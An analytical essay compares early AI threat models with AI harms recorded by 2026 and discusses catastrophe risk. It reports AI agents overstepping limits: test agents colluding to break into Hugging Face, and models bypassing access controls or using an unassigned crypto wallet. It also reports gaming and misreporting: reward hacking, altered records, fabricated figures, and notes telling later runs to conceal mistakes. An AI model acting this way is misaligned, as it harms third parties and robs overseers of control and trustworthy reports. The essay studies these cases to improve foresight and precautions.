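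Tight coupling turned the lapse into a worldwide failure. Releasing updates in stages would have loosened the coupling, much as the five-second pause did in 2010, and limited the damage from almost any faulty update.

### Failures among AI systems

In 2018 Matthijs Maas argued that AI systems are prone to normal accidents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises the reasons: the systems are complex and opaque, they interact quickly, and their designers have goals besides safety and are racing competitors. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) similarly predicts more normal accidents as AI takes on broader roles. These are projections from Perrow's theory, and like the theory they classify whole industries, even though AI includes both loosely coupled systems, such as a chatbot that drafts letters for someone to check, and tightly coupled ones, such as a trading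 program.

Automated systems have already failed by interacting in unforeseen ways, though so far on a much smaller scale than catastrophe. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used simple pricing programs for the same biology textbook. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.2706 times the first's. Both programs worked as intended, but each round of changes raised the prices by about 27%, and the book reached $23.7 million before anyone stepped in.

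Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts failures among advanced AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists seven factors that make them more likely, such as network effects and selection pressures. In one of its examples of collusion, economists found that where two German petrol stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software, so testing either program alone would not have revealed the problem. The programs may have learned not to undercut each other.

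Studies of language-model agents have found many ordinary faults as well as failures in how agents interact. In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted by cause the failures of several popular systems in which agents divide up a task. Roughly a third arose between agents, for example when one ignored what another had told it. A larger share came from poor instructions or design, and the rest from inadequate checking. In early 2026 Natalie Shapira and colleagues gave agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of computers, and had 20 researchers interact with them for two weeks. The agents obeyed strangers, disclosed private information and passed unsafe practices to one another. The researchers were partly trying to provoke failures, so the study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they would.

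The closest thing to Three Mile Island in a system that depends on AI may be the 18 November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to detect automated visitors, and a file lists the features of each visit that the model considers. A change to database permissions duplicated entries in the file, which pushed it over a size limit and crashed the software that read it. Many people could not reach websites including ChatGPT and X. Because the system rebuilt the file every few minutes, sometimes correctly, the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page happened to go down at the same time, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

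*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a model's accuracy, argues that accidents can occur when no component has failed. An accurate model can therefore still be part of an unsafe system.

Using several models gives less protection when they make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A service that uses a second model to check the first will therefore miss more errors than it would if their mistakes were independent. No shared error of this kind is known to have caused a catastrophe, so the claim that one could is still a projection.

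Downer's *epistemic accidents*, which result from reasonable but mistaken beliefs, may describe AI failures better than Perrow's normal accidents. In 1988, for example, an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, killing a flight attendant. Engineers had designed the metal skin so that any tear would stop after a panel or two, and had good reasons to believe it would. Downer expects such accidents mostly in highly innovative technologies, and expects them to recur, unlike normal accidents. If developers held such a mistaken belief about a widely used AI model, every service built on it could have the same weakness.

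## Early AI threat models compared with the harms recorded by 2026

Researchers have been writing threat models for AI for decades, and by late 2026 AI systems had caused enough recorded harm to test some of them. None of that harm was catastrophic, but comparing it with the threat models provides the most direct evidence available on how well people foresee AI failures.

The result depends on how much detail a description needs in order to count, so it is safer to fix the documents and the scoring rule first. Five well-known documents from before 2020 cover much of what people in the field worried about:

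- In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would protect itself, gather resources and work around restrictions, whatever its goal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives a short version.
- In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how an AI far more capable than people might escape their control.
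- Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems about accidents, using an office-cleaning robot as their example.
- Miles Brundage and colleagues wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) about criminals, terrorists and governments who use AI to do harm.
- Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" (2019) describes people gradually losing control as AI gets better at pursuing whatever they can measure.

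A harm counts as *described* if at least one document has a passage specific enough to suggest a precaution that would have helped, which is the same standard used for the dam. It counts as *partly described* if a passage has roughly the right mechanism but the wrong victims, users or setting. Otherwise it counts as *absent*.

| Harm recorded by late 2026 | Score | Document | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
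| AI systems cheat on the measure used to train or test them | Described | Amodei and colleagues | "could in principle tamper with their reward implementations" |
| AI agents break out of a test and into other computers | Described | Omohundro | "will also try to break into other machines" |
| Attackers use AI to hack more targets | Described | Brundage and colleagues | "alleviate the existing tradeoff between the scale and efficacy of attacks" |
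| Fraudsters fake a voice or face | Described | Brundage and colleagues | "the use of speech synthesis for impersonation" |
| People make fake sexual images of others | Partly described | Brundage and colleagues | "state leaders seeming to make inflammatory comments" |
| Chatbots feed their users' delusions | Partly described | Christiano | "Persuading me, vs. helping me figure out what's true" |
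| Armies use AI to pick targets | Partly described | Bostrom | "judgment errors by the controlling AIs" |
| Developers train AI on people's work without consent | Absent | None | None |

The early writers did fairly well. Of the eight harms, they described four, partly described three and missed one. But these totals depend on how one divides the harms. Splitting fraud into fake voices and fake faces would add one to the harms they described, just as sorting disasters into finer categories changed the Good–Turing estimate.

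### Cheating on a test and breaking out of it

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that the designers did not intend. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and might just close its eyes. They expected reward hacking to become more common as AI systems grew more complex, because complex systems offer more ways to cheat. They also noted that the score has to be computed somewhere, so an agent with a wide enough range of actions might tamper with the computation. They suggested precautions such as isolating the agent from its reward signal and setting *trip wires*, which are deliberate weaknesses that raise an alarm when an agent exploits them.

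In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, when hundreds of them broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises OpenAI's investigation and an analysis by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

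METR and Redwood found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, although news reports often described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers. The agents already had a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended, and they wanted to make the scorer accept those answers as genuine. They also altered records of what they had done. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% came from the hardest 22%, some of which may have been impossible.

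This very closely matches the 2016 passage about tampering with the score, and a well-placed trip wire might have raised the alarm. But Amodei and colleagues had pictured one robot in an office, not hundreds of agents helping each other to cheat. The engineer Eric Drexler did consider collusion in 2019, and wrote that it "can readily be avoided" if AI systems have, for example, different roles and different knowledge. OpenAI's test did not meet that condition, because its agents had similar tasks and a place to leave each other messages.

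The break-in also fits Omohundro's prediction that an AI would "treat any barriers as problems to solve", and Bostrom's that a confined AI might "use its hacking superpower to escape its confinement". But Omohundro expected an AI to break into other machines to copy itself or gain resources, whereas these agents were after a test score. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in a monitor based on news reports, no agents left OpenAI's network. If that is right, they attacked other companies from inside it.

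The motive mattered less than the behaviour for choosing precautions, because cutting the test environment off from the internet and monitoring it more closely would have helped in either case. OpenAI did not know about the break-in for about a week. After Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had hacked it, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. Three days later it found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

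*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". The event itself may have been unprecedented, but people had been describing something like it for 18 years. An OpenAI engineer described it as the company's second breakout, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which adds that Anthropic had found three cases of its own models hacking outside companies during tests. Anthropic traced those cases to a contractor that had left internet access open by mistake. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the two companies mostly blamed small operational mistakes and tasks that were too hard.

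### Nineteen published cases

In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing cases in which its models had acted against their developers' wishes. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes the first six. By 16 October there were 19, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later. They include these:

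- An agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had initially blocked its request.
- An agent paid for something it needed with a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it.
- A model in training left notes for its later runs telling them to conceal mistakes. Another left notes, 27 times, telling itself not to be subservient.
- An agent could not find the earnings figures it was looking for, so it made some up.
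- A model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

The wallet incident is a small example of what Omohundro expected when he warned that even a chess-playing AI would "try to steal resources". But he pictured an AI that took what it needed without caring whom it hurt. This model's written reasoning included questions about whether it had permission and whether the payment was ethical, followed by the conclusion that the money was "effectively abandoned". That looks more like a person making an excuse than like indifference. The difference could affect the remedy, because training might make a model less likely to accept its own excuses.

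In the hospital case, OpenAI's automated grader marked some answers correct even though the agent had bypassed access controls. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the Hugging Face break-in may have a similar cause. When a grader fails to detect cheating, it rewards the agent for it, which makes the agent more likely to cheat again. Amodei and colleagues had warned that an agent that finds an easy way to score well has no reason to stop using it.

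The count of nineteen is incomplete. OpenAI's disclosure scheme is voluntary, and journalists and outside researchers had reported some of its incidents before the company did. Fortune (2026) found in September that the agents' activity was more widespread than OpenAI had disclosed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases from several developers, including 25 in which the agent both exceeded its task and used some deception. The agent did not effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence in any of them, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

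The way companies find such incidents probably also makes the early writers look more accurate than they were. Engineers build monitors to look for behaviour that someone has already described, such as cheating or concealment, so those behaviours are the most likely to be recorded. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. If monitors miss that many ordinary faults, they may miss unfamiliar ones even more often.

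Many people had dismissed the early warnings. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled that he had expected colleagues to agree that the problem needed work, but that red-faced audience members had stood up and screamed. Such scepticism lasted at least ten years, as shown by the title of a 2018 blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a project at Utrecht University, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*. The breakout was a discounted pathway for these critics, but "unaddressed" is a better term for the developers of 2026, who knew about reward hacking and were working on it. OpenAI said it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had seen, but that some still slipped through.

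### Harm that people do with AI

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to reduce the work needed for labour-intensive hacking, so that attackers could pursue many targets at once. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese state had sponsored had used its AI model, Claude, to attack about 30 organisations. Claude had done 80–90% of the work, and a few of the attacks had succeeded. The prediction was good, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did not include it because the paper covered only accidents. Amodei and colleagues supported work on security and other social effects of AI, but left them out of that paper. Planners who rely on a single list of threats can therefore miss harms that were outside its scope.

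The same 2018 document covers fraud by impersonation. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) describes several companies that lost money to *deepfakes* (realistic fake video or audio) of their own executives. A firm that had taken the 2018 warning seriously could have required a second check before any large payment.

The 2018 document anticipated sexual deepfakes less well because its scenarios for fake video are political. Authenticating leaders' speeches does not help a teenager whose classmates make a fake nude picture of her. She needs limits on the apps that produce such pictures. Li and colleagues found that every tool they could identify was based on an openly released model such as Stable Diffusion. Noticing the problem in 2018 would have taken little imagination, since people had begun posting AI-generated fake pornography of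 actresses online in late 2017.

It is harder to judge whether early threat models anticipated the harm to chatbot users. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that a very long exchange with ChatGPT drew a user into delusion. Families have also sued chatbot companies after teenagers who had confided in the companies' chatbots killed themselves. Christiano's contrast between persuading people and helping them find the truth identifies one likely cause, because a chatbot trained to win approval may agree with whatever its user believes. But Christiano was writing about a whole society losing control of events, and nothing in the essay would have led a company to watch for harm to a single user during long conversations with its chatbot.

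The five documents partly missed the danger of companion chatbots, though it had been in print for almost 50 years. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled his surprise that short exposure to it could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

Bostrom imagined a military drone that fires at civilians because its AI makes a mistake. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that some officers spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts check its targets. If the officers are right, a person already had to approve each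 attack, which is the obvious precaution against Bostrom's drone, and it did little good. A useful warning would have been that people might approve a machine's suggestions too quickly.

The only harm missing from all five documents is training AI on people's writing, pictures or personal data without their consent. Li and colleagues found problems with the collection or use of data in 86 of 499 incidents, or 17%. Although the AI safety writers left this harm out, legal scholars had discussed it. Benjamin Sobel, for example, published a long article on machine learning and copyright in 2017.

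### Predictions that did not come true as written

For years, people who worried about AI debated whether a superhuman system could persuade someone to let it out of a "box", a computer with no internet connection. Companies instead connected weaker systems to the internet and sold access to millions of people.

*We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forum post, says that, to the writer's knowledge, nobody had highlighted the possibility that companies would gradually release useful AI for profit and find it hard to stop. The post treats this as an avoidable oversight. A commenter replied that two texts had raised the possibility. In 2015, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy argued that confining AI would be of limited value because there was an incentive to deploy it as soon as it worked, and Sotala returned to the point in chapter 22 of a 2018 book. Another reader had bought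 the book but never reached that part.

But when *What predictions from theoretical AI Safety research have been confirmed* (freedomandutility, 2024) asked another forum for successes, the most popular answer was that people would choose to let the AI out of the box. The first forum treated the same outcome as an oversight. They disagree because "people let the AI out" is general enough to cover different threats. Someone who feared a persuasive AI would have trained its guards to resist, which does nothing about a company that wants to sell its product. If we judge predictions by the precautions people would have taken in response, Sotala and Yampolskiy described what happened and the debate about persuasion missed it.

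Confinement did return in testing, where OpenAI's agents were kept in a kind of box and escaped by hacking rather than by talking their way out. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. The old picture of a boxed AI was therefore quite useful for laboratories, although it was wrong about products.

Other expectations fit the technology badly. Omohundro thought that self-improving systems would develop an explicit *utility function*, a formula that gives every outcome a value, and would guard it. Nobody has written such a formula for today's language models or found one inside them. His example was a chess robot that resists being switched off. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for about 20 years without resisting shutdown, because they evaluate only moves on the board. He would probably answer that he meant systems able to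 reason about their own situation. In 2025 Palisade Research asked some general-purpose language models to beat a strong chess program, and a few tampered with the game instead of playing it.

Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to win. The agents of 2026 misbehaved while people could still stop them and study more than a thousand of their transcripts. This counts against the treacherous turn as a description of those agents, but it doesn't rule out a model that successfully hides its aims, because such a model would not appear in any database.

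### An AI model grades the early texts

The break-in led one member of the AI safety community to ask Claude how accurate several documents from before 2015 had been. Claude judged that *Superintelligence* and a 2006 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, were both mostly right about the nature of the problem but mostly wrong about what form the technology would take. It also found that some of Omohundro's drives had appeared, though in systems unlike those he expected.

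The verdict is sensible and agrees with the scores in the table, but it adds little independent support. The person who requested the assessments did not check them, and chose the documents after an event that seemed to confirm their predictions. One document was a 2013 conversation whose participants included that person and Dario Amodei, who now runs the company that makes Claude. Asking Claude to check its own findings may have reduced careless mistakes, but Claude still knew what had happened.

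Hindsight bias also affects anyone choosing in 2026 which passages to compare with the recorded harms. They could easily quote Omohundro on AI systems breaking into other machines and skip his claims about utility functions. Scoring every prediction in each document would be fairer.

### Risk lists and incident databases

Two larger comparisons do not rely on a few famous documents. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collects the risks that developers mention in *model cards*, the information sheets that accompany AI models on Hugging Face. It compares these with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks, and with 869 incidents recorded by January 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports.

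| Kind of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

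Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. This is convincing for developers, who rarely mention malicious use although it accounts for more than a fifth of incidents. It is less convincing for researchers, because people sorted the researchers' risks into categories while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the researchers' risks, it assigned 32 to malicious use and 26 to misinformation that people had put elsewhere, about 3 percentage points each. If it did the same with the incidents, much of the gap between the researchers' risks and the recorded incidents comes from the sorting. Rao and colleagues say that many of these differences were not clear errors, because the categories overlap.

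Both groups had listed every category in the table, so a small share reflects less emphasis rather than an omission. The people who wrote the lists also did not mean the shares as forecasts. A researcher may write about a harm because it would be severe or slow to appear, rather than because they expect newspapers to report it soon.

A simpler explanation for many of the developers' omissions is that most developers had not tried to imagine what could go wrong, just as the officials had not applied their methods for detecting surprise attacks. Of 461,181 model cards, only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the template unchanged. So only about 2% of all the cards described any risk.

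A category's share of past incidents can also be a poor guide to future risk. "AI pursuing its own goals" made up less than 1% of the incidents up to January 2025. Anyone who used that figure to set priorities would have given little attention to the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in 18 months later.

Li and colleagues studied generative AI alone and sorted their 499 incidents by hand. They found malicious use in 198 of them, and most incidents harmed people who were not using the system. They blamed only six incidents on a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use. They needed 41 kinds of harm to describe the incidents, and earlier work had named 40 of these kinds. The new one was "overburdening ecosystems", as when so many people sent AI-written stories to magazines that editors stopped taking online submissions.

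The result of 40 out of 41 shows that by 2025 researchers had a name for nearly every kind of harm in the news. It doesn't show that they had named those harms before they happened, because the earlier lists were recent and scholars had built one of them partly from incident reports. A list compiled after deepfake fraud began, for example, would naturally include it. The mix of harms had also changed. An earlier study of 639 incidents with all kinds of AI found that most harmed the system's own user and that most involved no malice.

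Both comparisons depend on what becomes public. Li and colleagues warn that deepfakes of well-known people make good news stories, while companies have little reason to report faults they find during development. A database of single events also leaves out harm that builds up slowly, such as people losing the habit of thinking for themselves. When reports lacked the detail to show whether anyone had suffered, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they scored the case as if the advice had been wrong.

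Sidhu and colleagues add that databases and laws define "incident" differently. Some include near misses, but the OECD and the EU's AI Act count only harm that has occurred. Other high-risk industries collect reports of near misses, but no widely used system does so for AI. Categories also go out of date. A list of AI methods drawn up before the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

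### Tests for failures that nobody has named

Developers often check a model's safety with *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions or tasks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and sorted them by how well people already understood the risk:

- 170 test for known risks in known ways, for example by checking whether a fixed set of prompts gets a model to produce harmful text.
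- 33 search for new forms of a known risk.
- 5 test for problems that specialists have documented but safety testers usually ignore, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data.
- 2 look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

One of the last two used language models to write large numbers of new tests, and the other had several models interact.

The count exaggerates a real imbalance. A benchmark is usually a fixed test, and people can hardly write a fixed test for something they haven't thought of. When an open-ended search finds a new failure, the next benchmark for it goes into the first group. Companies also look for surprises in other ways, such as paying outsiders to attack a model. Yu and colleagues also make the more practical complaint that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks come with a statement of which risks they cover. Without one, people can easily mistake a good score on known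 risks for general safety.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to search for AI failures without a list of them. OpenAI used a reasoning model to infer what had gone wrong from how people responded to its models' answers. As with the ozone measurements at Halley Bay, nobody has to name the failure beforehand. But the method needs a user who notices the problem and survives to react to it. It suits common, annoying faults and would be of little use against a disaster that happens once.

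### How far the recorded harms are from catastrophe

Downloading hospital statistics is far less serious than killing millions of people, and the ability to foresee small harms may not extend to catastrophes. Common harms give people many chances to notice them, and each one reported in the news improves the next list of possible harms. A catastrophe might come from a capability that no current system has, leaving no earlier, smaller version to learn from. However, Omohundro and Bostrom had no incidents to copy when they described the breakout as one step towards something much worse.

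So far, only the early steps of their accounts have happened. In a *rogue deployment*, AI agents run without their developer's knowledge or control. METR marks the incidents in its collection that came close to what this would require, but it judged that keeping a rogue deployment going against a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the abilities it had observed.

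## Whether AI catastrophe is likelier to come from an unwritten threat model

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so there are no cases to check against threat models written beforehand. But a few people who study these risks have said how they would divide the risk between written and unwritten threat models, and there are arguments for making either share larger.

### How researchers have divided the risk

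In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at about 1 in 6 over the next hundred years. He gave "unaligned" AI, roughly AI whose goals conflict with people's, a 1 in 10 chance of causing one, and unforeseen risks of human origin a 1 in 30 chance. By his estimates, these unforeseen risks made up about a fifth of the total risk and were together a third as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe.

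These figures don't quite answer the question about AI, because Ord's unforeseen risks could come from any technology, and an AI catastrophe of a kind nobody had described might belong under either heading. Ord also warned that each estimate could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction. If the AI figure were three times too high and the unforeseen one three times too low, unforeseen risks would be three times as dangerous as AI.

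A survey from the same year did ask about AI alone. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked 135 researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five well-known scenarios and a catch-all, "other scenarios". The 75 who replied gave each named scenario a median of 10% to 12.5%, and gave "other scenarios" a median of 20% and a mean of 25%. Some respondents described the other scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up.

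The respondents' median confidence in these numbers was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The students and mechanics who saw pruned fault trees put too little in the catch-all category, and if researchers do the same, the true figure is higher. It could also be lower, because a few of the "other" scenarios were variations on the named ones and people have written many more AI threat models since 2020. The claim is true only if the unlisted share is at least twice what these researchers estimated, so it needs good arguments.

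### New abilities and clever opponents

One argument for expecting an unwritten threat model is that AI is new and general. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with medicine. Doctors checking whether a new drug damages the liver already know what liver damage looks like, so they only have to find out how often the drug causes it. With AI, people may not know which harm to look for. A reactor has one purpose, but people use the same AI model to write software, check contracts and answer medical questions, and it can fail differently in each.

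That makes the list of possible causes very long, but the list of possible catastrophes is much shorter. Few kinds of event could kill several million people, such as disease, war, famine and perhaps a long failure of power and water supplies. Carpenter and colleagues themselves give four classes of catastrophic AI risk: disrupted infrastructure, failing energy systems, biological weapons and military escalation. Even if an AI system started an epidemic in a way nobody had described, hospitals would still need masks and vaccines.

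AI's abilities have also surprised experts, but mostly by arriving early. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that these abilities often emerge faster than experts expect, which leaves safety measures behind. If the ability to help someone make a pathogen arrives eight years earlier than expected, the threat model is still right, and the pathway is on the list, but nobody has built the defences yet. An unlisted pathway would open only if AI gained an ability that nobody had thought of.

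The argument from opponents is better, because an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can read a safety plan. If planners defend every route they have written down, the attacker will look for one they haven't. Carpenter and colleagues worry that misaligned AI systems might do this too, by choosing harmful actions that people have not imagined. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, notes in a July essay, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026), that a player much cleverer than an opponent may have moves the opponent doesn't know exist.

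If this is right, listing threats could push the risk towards unlisted ones. But an attacker has no reason to invent a new method while an old one still works. Al Qaeda did not need a new method in 2001, because cockpit doors were still weak. So the argument is a reason to expect attacks by *undefended* routes, which are all unwritten only once planners have defended against every threat on their lists.

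For AI, the argument also requires a system that plans against its overseers, and Barak thinks today's models don't do this. When they fail at a task, the failure is related to the task. For example, a model may follow the letter of an instruction and ignore its purpose, but it doesn't pretend to work on the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. Barak doesn't think models lack the ability to do so. An OpenAI model recently refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry, and a summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, so it could clearly carry out a long plan.

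The agents that broke into Hugging Face for a test score mostly fit this description. But they also altered records, so a model doesn't need an unrelated goal to work against the people watching it. Barak accepts that more capable models might start to scheme, and people might fail to notice a model that schemed well.

### Harms that make each other worse

A catastrophe might instead come from several familiar harms at once. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides this idea into three claims:

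1. AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and the spread of biological weapons.
2. These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The combined damage will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe, or to amount to one.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Suppose a cyberattack and an epidemic would each do 100 units of damage if nobody responded, and a government that faced only one of them could prevent 80% of the damage. If they happen years apart, they do 20 units each, or 40 in total. If they happen together and the government can prevent only 40% of the damage from each, they do 60 units each, or 120 in total, which is three times as much even though neither is more dangerous in itself.

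Bales describes four ways in which harms from AI could weaken a society's response like this:

- Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies can use up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can buy protection from many harms, so the people with the most power to act may have the least reason to.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

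From there, Bales sees three routes to catastrophe. A small group might gain power that nobody can take back. Competition might push companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions to AI until people no longer control the outcome. Or an AI system that seeks power might seize it much more easily in a society already in trouble.

Bales argues only that all this is plausible enough to study. Bales deliberately leaves out AI's benefits and interactions that would reduce harm, such as an early accident that leads to stricter rules, so we can't infer from the paper how likely a polycrisis is. Kasirzadeh's similar model, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), contrasts a sudden takeover with a gradual build-up of smaller disruptions that eventually crosses a critical threshold.

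Planners may not need a separate threat model for every combination of harms, although the number of combinations seems at first to be a strong reason to expect catastrophe from an unwritten one. Ten harms can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and nobody is going to write a threat model for each. But Bales tentatively suggests limiting the concentration of power and protecting society's ability to deal with problems cooperatively, and both would help against many of the combinations. Because the polycrisis leads to useful precautions, it now counts as a written threat model, though a rather vague one. Someone who counts every combination separately will find that most are unwritten, just as finer categories raise the Good–Turing estimate.

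### Scenario writers and underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to make the unwritten part smaller. They sort possible catastrophes into three groups:

- *Observed* events have already happened.
- *Imagined* events have not happened, but someone has described them in enough detail to estimate their cost.
- *Unimagined* events are ones that, in the paper's phrase, "God alone knows".

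Events move only forwards through these groups. Without any planning, people learn about an unimagined event when it happens to them. Writing scenarios lets them learn about some of these events earlier. Carpenter and colleagues want an organisation to do this regularly, in rounds:

1. A team writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost.
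3. The organisation adds these estimates to those for events that have already happened.
4. It publishes the story and the new total, and starts another round if the next story seems worth its cost.

The US Treasury already does something similar for terrorism. It asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues describe a scenario in which a terrorist uses a model's advice to make a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then ride in. The detail shows where someone could intervene, for example by watching for suspicious requests to the model or checking laboratories' supplies.

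The mathematics treats catastrophes of each kind as arriving at random. If a kind happens *λ* times a year on average and costs *ξ* each time, its expected cost is *λξ* a year. The total is the sum over all kinds:

total = observed *λξ* + imagined *λξ* + unimagined *λξ*

The organisation's estimate covers the first two terms. An analyst who writes no scenarios still has probability *π* of thinking of an imagined event, and so on average misses (1 − *π*)*λξ* of its cost.

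Suppose familiar AI accidents happen once every ten years and cost £1 billion each, while a catastrophe has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and would cost £100 billion. The expected costs are £0.1 billion and £0.5 billion a year, or £0.6 billion together. An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of the catastrophe would estimate £0.2 billion on average, a third of the correct total.

This does not prove that the procedure works. The model measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' own figures, which it assumes are right on average, although no disaster has tested them. The Treasury's exercise is also a limited precedent, since the Treasury mainly asked insurers how large the losses would be. Estimating the probability is harder. Lehman's analysts described a fall in house prices very well but gave it a probability of only 5%.

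Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters to work separately from the writers, so that a story isn't judged more probable because it is frightening. This is a sensible protection against alarm, but it doesn't protect against complacency. A sceptical underwriter in 1999 could easily have agreed with the FAA that a suicide hijacking was a last resort.

The procedure also works less well against clever opponents. Carpenter and colleagues suggest hiding some scenarios from misaligned AI systems, but this conflicts with publishing each story, and they admit that secrecy would make it harder to share information. Writers may also keep inventing events similar to ones they already know.

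The estimate leaves out unimagined events, so it can't show whether they make up most of the risk. Carpenter and colleagues warn that a team with a long list of scenarios might become overconfident about what remains. But in their model, the unlisted share falls with each good scenario and may rise again with each new AI ability.

### How much the written threat models cover

People who doubt that AI catastrophe is likelier to come from an unwritten threat model can point to how many threats have already been described. Grey and Segerie cover misuse by people, misalignment, and systemic risks that arise from AI's place in society, along with conditions that make all of these worse, such as competitors racing each other. They also cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks. Many of these fit no single category, but they have still been written down.

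Barak's essay sorts the ways in which AI could turn out very badly for the United States or the world into five overlapping families:

- People use AI for a catastrophic cyberattack, or for an attack with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- People lose control of AI systems.
- A few people gain control of a country that is now democratic.
- Authoritarian countries gain power over democratic ones.
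- The "hot mess", a catch-all, in which many things go wrong and no single cause explains the result.

It is hard to think of an AI catastrophe outside all five, but that does not prove much, because "people lose control of AI systems" is about as specific as "the dam fails". A better test is how many of the threats come with a useful precaution. For biological attacks, Barak recommends early detection of new viruses, fast vaccines and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The first two would help however the attacker obtained the pathogen. The advice on loss of control is less specific, and is mostly to monitor models throughout training and use. The early threat models did reasonably well by this standard when scored against the recorded harms.

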